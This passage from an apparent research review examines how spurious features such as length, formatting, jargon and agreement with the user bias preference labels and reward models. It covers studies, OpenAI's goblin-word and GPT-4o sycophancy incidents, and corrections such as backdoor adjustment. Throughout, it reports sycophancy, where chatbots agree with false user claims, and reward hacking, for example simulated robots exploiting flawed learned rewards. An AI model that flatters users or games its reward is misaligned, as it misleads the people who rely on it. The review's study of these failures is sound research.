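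Three reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each scored responses that agreed with the user above responses that corrected the user on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The larger models did no better, although three models from different families are too few to establish a trend.

The researchers then tested whether these scores predict behaviour. They split the prompts by which kind of response scored higher on average, and applied best-of-N sampling to a different language model. As N increased, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less often on the others.

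Much of this follows from the design, since the same reward model divided the prompts and selected the responses. But the prediction could have failed for two reasons. First, the scores used to divide the prompts came from responses written under instructions, half to support the user and half to be accurate, whereas best-of-N chose among another model's ordinary responses. Second, best-of-N depends on which responses score highest, and the group with the higher average doesn't necessarily contain them. The average gap was still a good enough guide.

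The language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. Without a matching run on a reward that favours correction, this comparison can't show that the reward's bias towards agreement caused the increase.

The 30–40% figure is uncertain. The instruction to support the user probably made the responses more encouraging, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length or sentiment, so the reward models may have rewarded that tone. In one of their prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, and one of their sample prompts, which asks for the chatbot's favourite colour, contains no false belief to correct.

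### A labeller's goal that comes with the prompt

Testing what a reward model learns requires control over the training data, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar had in their experiment with labellers who judged either helpfulness or harmlessness. The labeller's goal is a confounder because it affects both the prompts they write and the responses they prefer. The labels always followed the stated goal, so the experiment tests sampling correlation and the loss of overlap without label bias.

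The data came from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons with separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for each part, based on the other part's goal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar drew training sets of 30,000 comparisons in which the labelling goal matched the prompt type in 50% to 100% of cases. A 50% match rate means no correlation between the two, and a 90% match rate means a correlation of 0.8.

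The experiment compared three reward model designs, all of which received the labeller's goal as an input. The base model fed the goal and a representation of the text into a single network. The multi-head model first processed the text without the goal, then passed the result to a separate output network for each goal. The adversarial model added a network that predicted the goal from the processed text, and training rewarded the main model when this prediction failed. The aim was to remove information about the type of prompt, which would reveal the goal.

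The table gives each model's accuracy on new comparisons where the goal and the type of prompt didn't match. Guessing would score 50%.

| Match rate in training | Base | Multi-head | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

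The base model's lead over guessing halves as the match rate rises from 50% to 100%. But its accuracy on matched comparisons rises over the same range, from 60.9% to 64.1%, so a developer who tested only on data like the training set would see an improvement.

The network's design helps as long as some mismatched examples remain. The adversarial model is 4.6 points ahead of the base model at a match rate of 80%, but 1.4 points behind it at 100%, where the order of the three models reverses. At 100%, the type of prompt and the goal are the same variable in the training data, so the adversarial network can't remove one and keep what depends on the other.

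At a match rate of 90%, 3,000 of the 30,000 training comparisons are mismatched. These comparisons raise the adversarial model's accuracy from 53.5% to 58.9%, more than half of the improvement from a fully balanced set.

Their second experiment used labels that followed a mixture of truthfulness and instruction-following. One of the correlations they planted between the two scores, 0.6, is close to the 0.63 found across the whole of UltraFeedback, the dataset they used. At that planted correlation, the reward model correctly predicted 67.8% of preferences on new pairs of the same kind. On pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it correctly predicted 59.7%, compared with 64.5% when the training correlation was zero.

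Only such opposed pairs reveal how labellers weigh the two qualities against each other. If the differences in score are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the share of opposed pairs is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

The share of comparisons that bear on the question is 50% at ρ = 0, about 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. At 0.9, a set of 15,000 comparisons, the size used here, would contain only about 2,150 of them.

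In both experiments the researchers left the underlying language model unchanged and trained a small network on its representations. A reward model trained in full might separate the features better. The researchers also measured only how well the learned rewards predicted preferences, and didn't optimise anything against those rewards.

### Planted words and dates in preferred answers

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, tested how planted features affected the trained chatbot. In some of their datasets, the preferred answer in either 10% or 90% of the training pairs contained a word or date unrelated to its correctness, and the rejected answer lacked it. In others, they narrowed the range of preferred answers, for example by making "no answer" the preferred answer to every question about a passage of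 text.

The experiments used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained by three methods that don't need a separate reward model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates the preferred answers and ignores the rejected ones. DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models, with the pattern in 10% and in 90% of the data.

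| Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words in mathematics solutions | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Common words in answers about a passage | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Dates in answers about a passage | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Every preferred answer is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

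The first three patterns are spurious features in the usual sense, and they did no visible harm. Accuracy changed by at most 2.4 points and rose more often than it fell. Shuieh and colleagues measured only whether answers were right, and didn't report how often the trained models used the planted words or dates, so the results don't show whether the models learned the features. Adding a superfluous date to a correct answer leaves it correct, so a model could have learned that feature completely and kept the same accuracy, like the hypothetical model that gives all its answers in a confident tone.

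The fourth pattern does reduce accuracy, because it replaces the right answer. SFT lost the most accuracy, as expected of a method that imitates its training examples. DPO may have been robust only because the training hardly changed the models. Its accuracy on questions about a passage was close to 30% with nearly every planted pattern. A comparison with the models before training would settle this, but the results cover only the 10% and 90% conditions.

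### Earlier experiments with simulated agents

The idea that a reward can pass its tests and still fail when optimised comes from work on simulated robots and simple games. The feeding robot of Tien and colleagues was the mildest of three failures in their study. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons based on the true reward:

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
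|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the example data, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight. The robot could spin much faster than in any of the examples, so even this small weight produced a high predicted reward. When the researchers removed the joint angles and speeds from the reward model's inputs, performance improved dramatically.

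Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help the feeding robot, because its reward model had misused a relevant one, the position of the spoon. Hiding a relevant input made the robot perform much worse. In one set of runs, it succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4% when it couldn't. A robot trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing input was a problem only for the reward model. Without it, the reward model put more weight on joint angles and other correlated inputs. This matches the calculation in which a reward model with an imperfect measure of correctness puts weight on a spurious feature even though the labels are unbiased.

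*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) introduced six grid-based games with deliberately planted correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. In the example data, the water is often still because the agent has reached its goal and stopped, so a reward model may learn to reward still water. In the other three, the goal has its usual position or colour in 90% of training games but can have any position or colour in the test.

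Whether the reward model learned the true goal depended partly on chance. In a game with a strip of lava to cross, standard preference learning averaged a return of 8.7 (standard deviation 12.8) over five runs that differed only in their random starting point. Each run learned either the goal or the planted cue. A method that chose the most informative comparisons and used them to rank all the examples averaged 17.7 (standard deviation 2.0) with the same number of comparisons. Its advantage was much smaller in two of the three games with a 90% correlation. The main comparison includes no games without a planted cue, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall the cues caused.

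### Planted bias and random noise

The overall error rate of the labels is a poor measure of the risk that a reward model will learn the spurious feature, because random errors don't favour any feature. Suppose the feature and correctness disagree in 20% of texts. If a quarter of all labels flip at random, an ideal reward model still ranks every right text above every wrong one. An annotator who follows the feature with probability λ = 0.6 and otherwise judges correctly mislabels only 12% of texts, but an ideal reward model trained on those labels ranks wrong texts with the feature above right texts without it.

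Random label noise can still do harm when data are limited. Tien and colleagues flipped 10% of their preference labels at random and, in separate runs, simulated people who choose between two movements with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The trained robots did far worse than with perfect labels, although the reward models stayed accurate on unseen comparisons. With the probabilistic choices, the models' accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels.

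Noise of this kind hides the few comparisons that could have distinguished the spurious feature from the true cause, so the reward model relies on whatever correlates with both. The noise itself doesn't create a preference for the spurious feature. The remedy is to collect more data, or more of the informative comparisons. A developer may find it hard to tell noise from bias, since both can produce a reward model that predicts held-out labels well but fails when optimised.

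### How strong the planted features were

The rubric experiments show that consistently rewarding an irrelevant feature is enough to make a model produce it, often making the model's work worse. The experiments with controlled training data show that a correlation created by sampling is enough to make a reward model score new examples wrongly. Neither result depends on assumptions about what human labellers like.

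The experiments don't show how large the problem is outside the laboratory. Wang, Hao and colleagues chose a bonus of half the quality scale and added it whenever the second judge detected the feature. Even their smallest bonus, 0.3, would outweigh most differences between two competent answers. A real labeller might give a tenth of that, and only when the answers are otherwise hard to separate. The correlation of 0.63 in UltraFeedback is one of the few planted strengths with a counterpart in real data, but it links two desirable qualities, neither of which is spurious. For length, tone and agreement, the size of the bonus has to be estimated from the choices that people and language-model judges make.

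## Evidence from real preference data and deployed chatbots

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2024) reported that preference labels correlate with response length. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) found sycophancy in five chatbots and pointed to human preference data as a possible cause. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have quantified both effects, and their estimates depend heavily on the dataset and on what the researchers hold constant.

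### Length and formatting in human labels

MultiPref, a public dataset of chatbot comparisons, shows one of the stronger effects. It contains 10,461 pairs of responses, each judged by four of its 227 annotators. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) counts a response as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other one. Long responses won 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). Responses with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, beat plain ones almost exactly as often.

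Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found a weaker bias in 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, the training data of several widely used reward models. When only one of the two responses contained a list, it won 65.5% of the time. Responses with technical jargon won 54.4% of the time against responses without it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that winning responses were on average only 2.87 words longer than losing ones, though this figure covers all pairs and can hide a strong preference in those whose lengths differ a lot.

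### What a win rate leaves open

Label bias and sampling correlation could each produce a 73% win rate for longer responses. For example, if the longer answer were always the right one, annotators who ignored length and picked the right answer over the wrong one 73% of the time would produce the same win rate. Alternatively, annotators may value the detail in a longer answer, in which case length is part of what makes a response good and isn't spurious.

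Votes alone can't separate a shared bias from a real preference, as Xing's non-identifiability result implies. Ferrara and colleagues prove that knowing who cast each vote helps only in part. If the annotators' assignments overlap enough, the votes determine how much more one annotator favours length than another, but not how much of their shared preference is bias. Someone has to decide that, and Ferrara and colleagues call the decision normative.

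Sampling correlation is easier to address, because researchers can hold other features constant. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers judged answers to scientific questions. Their regression controlled for which language model wrote each answer, its citations, and its unique content, meaning how much of its content the other answer lacked. A one-standard-deviation increase in the length difference lowered an answer's chance of winning by 1.2 percentage points, which was not statistically different from zero. A one-standard-deviation increase in unique content raised it by 4.2 points. Longer answers usually contain more, and the regression credits that advantage to content. The length estimate therefore describes extra words that add nothing new, which SciArena's judges didn't reward.

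In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) experimentally changed the length of documents that lawyers compared. A language model first wrote legal documents at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers chose between pairs of them. The better document was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. The researchers then generated new versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers rejudged 300 of their earlier pairs with these replacements. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

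These win rates fit the model aT + bZ, where T is the intended level of quality and Z is whether the document is the longer one. The log-odds are a + b = 0.86 before the change and a − b = −0.25 after it, so a is 0.30 and b is 0.56. Length therefore counted for almost twice as much as the intended difference in quality. The lawyers may have had good reasons to prefer longer documents, since a longer legal analysis can make more useful points, and Yang and colleagues say that their design can't separate length bias from substance. In the original comparisons, the size of the length gap made no clear difference to how often the better document won.

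In medicine, there is evidence that people sometimes prefer lower-quality answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning responses to clinical questions were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with scores on the criteria most relevant to safety. This doesn't show that length caused the choices, but it makes it hard to argue that annotators picked longer answers because they were safer.

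How strongly the labels favour a feature isn't enough to predict what a trained model will do. The MultiPref labels favoured longer answers and Markdown equally. When Ferrara and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on these labels by DPO, its answers grew from 289 to 385 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average. The share with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between training runs. The model had still learned the preference for Markdown, since it predicted annotators' choices 6.6 percentage points more accurately on pairs that differed in formatting than on pairs that didn't.

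### Agreement and confidence

In MultiPref, agreement with the user affects human labels less than length does. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model score responses in three datasets from 0 (strongly challenges the user's claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). The model also recorded whether each claim was valid. Its labels for whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority in 92% of 299 checked examples. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the more agreeable response minus the share won by the less agreeable one.

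| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two responses were equally agreeable. In the rest, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. These rates correspond to log-odds of 0.36 and 0.10, compared with 0.99 for length in MultiPref.

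Part of this preference is a preference for correct answers, because endorsing a valid claim is usually right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the claim that annotators generally reward flattery. They also note that a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a model to associate agreement with reward through sampling correlation.

The 23.4-point gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is harder to excuse. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users, whereas HH-RLHF's crowdworkers played the part of the user and Community Alignment's annotators took part in a study of diverse values. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts, their annotators and the models that wrote the responses, so the comparison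 supports the conjecture only weakly.

There is much less evidence on confidence. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website that collects votes on pairs of chatbot responses. It warns that longer, more confident or emoji-filled responses may win even when their information is no better, and that this effect is hard to separate from genuine preference. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which confident wording raised people's trust even in wrong answers. Annotators who trust a wrong answer more will probably choose it more often, but trust is not the same as a preference label.

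An answer's statements about its own safety or helpfulness can change a reward model's preference. In an example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a reward model preferred an answer that dated the signing of the Declaration of Independence to 2 August 1776 over one that gave 4 July. The preference reversed when the researchers added a warning to the first answer that it might be harmful or misleading, and a sentence to the second that it was helpful and safe. Because they changed both answers, the example doesn't show which addition mattered. A cautious reader might also mark down an answer that contains such a warning.

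### Rewriting responses to isolate a feature

If two responses differed only in the feature, sampling correlation couldn't explain a difference in their scores. A language model can approximate such a pair by rewriting a response to add or remove the feature, but it tends to change other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) deal with this in *RATE* by rewriting twice.

Let Re₁(x) be a rewrite of the text x that adds the feature, and Re₀(x) one that removes it. For a text that has the feature, RATE estimates the feature's effect on the reward as

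r(Re₁(Re₀(x))) − r(Re₀(x))

and for a text that lacks it as

r(Re₁(x)) − r(Re₀(Re₁(x)))

Both texts in each comparison are rewrites, so anything that rewriting does regardless of direction, such as correcting spelling, cancels out. Reber and colleagues prove that the average of these differences is an unbiased estimate if the accidental changes don't depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the feature, and if their effect on the reward simply adds to the feature's own effect.

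The researchers tested RATE on a feature that should have no effect on the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. The language model rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the errors without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When the model rewrote the new text to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. RATE compares the two rewrites, so it correctly gives an effect of zero. Across the whole test, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more errors, while a single rewrite and a plain comparison of averages both gave wrong estimates.

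For several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller effects of length than the plain comparison did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias other researchers have reported may come mainly from not controlling for other features. However, if a response is long because it contains extra facts, the first rewrite removes some of them and the second can't restore them, so RATE measures how a reward model responds to padding more than to detail. It also measures the reward model, not the labels, so a small effect doesn't show that annotators ignore length.

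Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people on pairs made by double rewriting. They tested five features, with 100 pairs each, and took the majority of three human judgements per pair. The four reward models were all trained on the Skywork collection.

The reward models preferred the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often, so on this feature the models had learned a real human preference, whether or not a developer would want to encourage it. The models preferred the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs. They disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, and in 39.4% of pairs over all five features.

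Jargon is the most interesting case because it had only a slight advantage in the training labels, and people liked it less when little else differed. Sampling correlation would produce the reward models' preference for jargon if jargon often accompanied good answers. But the reward models started from language models, so they could also have acquired the preference before they saw any labels. All four learned from the same data, so the comparison can't show what they would have learned from other labels. It also counts only which version scored higher, not by how much.

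### Labels from AI judges

Developers often use language models as judges because they cost less than human annotators. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same rewritten pairs to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These judges chose the more flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models trained on Skywork chose it slightly less often than people did.

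AI judges differ in how strongly they prefer longer answers. On the SciArena comparisons, Hou and colleagues found that Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers after the same controls, while Skywork's judge, the only one of the four trained specifically for judging, had a negligible preference. Adding an instruction to avoid length bias changed at most 3% of each judge's decisions. For questions about computer code, *DeepRepoQA* (2026) found a weak correlation of 0.18 between an answer's length and the gap between AI and human scores, so length explained about 3% of the variation in that gap.

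A judge's instructions can introduce a bias even when no person labels anything. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values from a list of 3,602, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses. They trained a small language model against scoring criteria that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the criteria emphasised the values than when they suppressed them, a modest effect given that the values were selected to produce it. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

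### Creature words in ChatGPT

Deployed chatbots provide a different kind of evidence because their developers can inspect the rewards used to train them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why ChatGPT began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

The habit was concentrated in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. These responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". They had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output.

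To find the cause, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but 76.2% requires at least 21. If there were 21 and each were an independent coin toss, 16 or more would favour creature words 1.3% of the time.

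Because the comparison was within tasks, differences between tasks can't explain the result. But responses that mention goblins may also be more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to measure playfulness. The creature words would then have spread because they accompanied good responses, like the copied suggestions in the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the output again would help to show whether the reward favoured the word itself. Either way, the word was a spurious feature, since it predicted the reward but wasn't part of the personality OpenAI wanted.

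The case doesn't show that annotators were biased. OpenAI never mentions annotators and doesn't say whether the reward came from a model trained on human preferences, a language model given written instructions, or something else. The company may have introduced the fault when it designed the reward, without any human labels.

OpenAI rewarded the habit only under the Nerdy instructions, but during training mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. OpenAI thinks that reusing outputs strengthened the effect. In its account, training made the words more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs became examples for later training, and the next model learned the words by imitation. OpenAI found many such examples in the training data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

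OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the personality. Removing a faulty reward doesn't undo its effects on later models trained on earlier models' outputs.

### The GPT-4o rollback

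In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift.

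A small change in weighting can reverse whether a combined reward favours agreement with the user. Suppose, with invented figures, that the main signal lowers the score of an agreeing response by 0.5 and user feedback raises it by 1. With weights of 70% on the main signal and 30% on feedback, agreeing lowers the combined reward by 0.05. With weights of 60% and 40%, it raises the reward by 0.10. Changes that seem harmless when tested one at a time can therefore have a different effect when combined.

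If OpenAI's account is right, this is the clearest public case of label bias in a deployed chatbot, because users' ratings depended on agreement as well as quality. As in Chatbot Arena, the people who rated the responses had also written the prompts. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it does not report how much more often users approved of responses that agreed with them, or any training run without the feedback reward. OpenAI also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any new training.

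OpenAI's tests before the release had the same weakness as held-out labels. The company tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between responses and their usage. The results were positive. But if users' ratings favour agreement, a more sycophantic model will do well on a test that relies on those ratings. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update.

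### Sycophancy from teacher models

A chatbot can also become sycophantic when nothing in its labels favours agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, a language model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer, for example by telling it that it was wrong. Averaged over 11 kinds of challenge, the model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after.

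Most of the increase came from a part of the data where no one had judged the responses individually. For each prompt, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected response, so the label records which model wrote the response. In the sycophancy test, the large model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one.

It is possible to work out exactly what reward such labels imply. Let p_C(x) and p_R(x) be the probabilities that the preferred and the rejected teacher write the text x. Given two texts, one from each teacher, the odds that x₁ is the preferred one are

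p_C(x₁)p_R(x₂) / (p_R(x₁)p_C(x₂))

The logarithm of these odds is r(x₁) − r(x₂), with r(x) = log(p_C(x)/p_R(x)). The Bradley–Terry model therefore fits the labels perfectly, and the reward is higher for anything the large model writes more often than the small one, whether or not it makes a response better. The teacher's identity is also a confounder in the strict sense, because it determines both the text and the label.

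Blank and colleagues directly checked whether the labels favoured agreement. A language-model judge classified 5.9% of the preferred responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with the user. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was preferred 10.6% of the time. By Shapira and colleagues' measure, those pairs should train a model to correct the user. Only 11 examples in the dataset contained a factual correction by the user, and none showed a model accepting a false correction.

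Before training, the model gave in 12% of the time. This rose to 35% after training with the large model's responses as the preferred ones, and fell to 0.6% after training on the same texts with the labels swapped. Six related methods that also contrast good and bad responses had effects at least as large as DPO's. Imitating the preferred responses alone produced less than half the increase, so the contrast between the teachers matters.

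The signal doesn't seem to come from just a few bad examples. Removing the 60,000 pairs that one detection method linked most closely to sycophancy didn't reduce it, while 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used another dataset, selecting 25,000 of 740,000 ordinary preference pairs by how much an instruction to be sycophantic would strengthen a teacher model's preference for the winning response. Models trained on these pairs became more sycophantic than models trained on a random selection.

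How the behaviour transfers is still unclear. The formula for r explains why a model would learn the differences between its teachers on the prompts in the data, but those prompts contain almost no challenges to an earlier answer, so the trained model must have generalised from other differences. Across 15 further pairs of teachers, the log ratio of their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. But larger models in the study were often more sycophantic, so this ratio may partly reflect the gap in size or ability. Blank and colleagues trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used a single type of test.

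Their findings show that a chatbot that becomes more sycophantic after preference training hasn't necessarily learned from people who liked being agreed with. To show that the labels were responsible, a developer would have to measure how much the labels favour agreement, then retrain the model with that preference removed. The findings don't establish what went wrong with GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained the model on pairs from different teachers, and teachers could explain the sudden change in April 2025 only if the update had altered that part of the data.

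## Adjusting a trained reward model for the feature

Retraining a reward model on better labels is expensive, so several groups have tried to correct an existing model's scores instead. One such correction is backdoor adjustment, a method from causal theory, and Song and colleagues have applied a version of it to process reward models. How well any such correction can recover the target property T depends on how much information the labels contain about T among texts with the same value of the spurious feature Z.

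### The backdoor formula

The ordinary expected label for a text x is an average over the two values of Z, with weights P(Z = z|X = x). A text that probably has the feature therefore gets most of its score from the case where the feature is present. Backdoor adjustment replaces these weights with the feature's overall frequencies:

E[Y|do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y|X = x, Z = z] P(Z = z)

The expression do(X = x) means setting the text to x, regardless of what would normally have produced it. Song and colleagues note that giving each value of Z a weight of one half is common, so that neither dominates.

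An example of the formula is the annotator who follows the feature with probability λ and otherwise judges correctness without error. Here only T needs to be held fixed, not the whole text. At λ = 0.3, a correct text has an expected label of 1.0 with the feature and 0.7 without it, which average to 0.85. An incorrect text has expected labels of 0.3 with the feature and 0 without it, which average to 0.15.

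| Text | Expected label, λ = 0.3 | Adjusted | Expected label, λ = 0.6 | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with the feature | 1.0 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Wrong, with the feature | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Right, without the feature | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Wrong, without the feature | 0.0 | 0.15 | 0.0 | 0.30 |

At λ = 0.3, right texts already scored above wrong ones, so the adjustment only removes the advantage that right texts with the feature had over right texts without it. At λ = 0.6, the adjustment corrects the ranking of right and wrong texts. Best-of-8 sampling would then pick a correct answer 99.7% of the time, up from 94.5%, and the share of selected answers with the feature would fall from 94% to 46%.

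The choice of weights doesn't affect the ranking in this example. If w is the weight on Z = 1, the adjusted score is (1 − λ)t + λw, so changing w moves every score by the same amount. The weights do affect the gap between right and wrong texts if the feature changes how carefully labellers check. Suppose labellers approve 90% of texts with the feature, whether right or wrong, and approve 60% of right texts and 10% of wrong ones without it. The adjusted gap is 0.5(1 − w), which is 0.25 with equal weights and 0.05 if w = 0.9.

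A developer can't apply the formula in this form, because T is unknown for a new text. But if they know λ, they can get the same adjusted scores by detecting whether the feature is present and subtracting λ(z − ½) from the model's score. To estimate λ properly, they need some texts whose correctness they know from another source. The gap in average score between texts with and without the feature is a poor estimate. At λ = 0.3 that gap was 0.58, of which 0.28 came from sampling correlation. Using 0.58 in place of λ would give a right text 0.71 with the feature and 0.99 without it, replacing a preference for the feature with a penalty on it.

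### Nothing to recover after total collapse

If the labels depend only on the feature, E[Y|X = x, Z = z] is the same for every text with a given z. The backdoor formula then averages the same two numbers with the same two weights for every text, so removing the feature's influence leaves all texts with the same score. At λ = 1 with equal weights, that score is 0.5.

Song and colleagues' explanation of reward hacking is in tension with their adjustment. They assume that the expected label is near 1 with the feature and near 0 without it, whatever the text. If it were exactly 1 and 0, their formula would give every text a score of P(Z = 1) and couldn't improve any choice between steps. If the expected label is instead at least 0.95 with the feature and at most 0.10 without it, and P(Z = 1) = 0.5, all adjusted scores lie between 0.475 and 0.55. Correctness could still determine the order within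 that range, so the adjustment might help, but only because the expected label still depends partly on the text.

When the collapse is nearly total, finding the remaining information also takes many labels. At λ = 0.95, labellers approve a right text without the feature 5% of the time and never approve a wrong text without it. A developer would need 59 independent labels of the right text to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one approval.

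Any gain from adjustment therefore implies that the collapse was partial, unless the developer has added information about correctness from outside the original labels.

### Conditions for a causal interpretation

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out when preference labels identify a causal effect. They imagine that each labeller has a definite answer for every pair of texts, including all the pairs they never see. Write Y(x₁, x₂) for the label that a person would give if shown x₁ and x₂. The average of Y(x₁, x₂) over people equals the observed E[Y|x₁, x₂] under three conditions:

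- consistency: the recorded label is the one that the person would give to that pair
- unconfoundedness: the pairs that people see are unrelated to how they would judge any pair
- overlap: every pair has some chance of being shown

Overlap can't hold in practice for whole texts, since a dataset contains a tiny fraction of all possible responses and most appear once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two weaker assumptions. A limited set of underlying features must capture everything about the texts that affects the reward, and every combination of those features must have some chance of occurring. A reward model can then predict the label for a new pair from earlier pairs with the same features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe these conditions as sufficient but not strictly necessary, because data from several environments can sometimes make up for a missing condition.

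When these conditions hold, the ordinary expected label is already causal and needs no adjustment. It can still be biased, because the causal effect of a text on its label includes the labeller's taste. If a developer assigns pairs at random to annotators who like long answers, every condition can be met, and the labels will correctly show that making an answer longer causes them to choose it.

Backdoor adjustment corrects a different problem, which is that some kinds of people label some kinds of text more often. For example, medical experts may ask specialised questions and also like jargon. In an invented example, experts choose a jargon-filled answer 80% of the time and other users 40%, and experts cast 90% of the votes on such answers, so the observed win rate is 76%. If experts make up only 20% of users, the backdoor formula gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 48%. This is the right figure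 for the whole population, but it still includes any liking for jargon within each group. The calculation also requires votes from both groups on the same kinds of answer, and there were none in the experiment where the labeller's goal always matched the type of prompt.

### A common cause or a path from text to label

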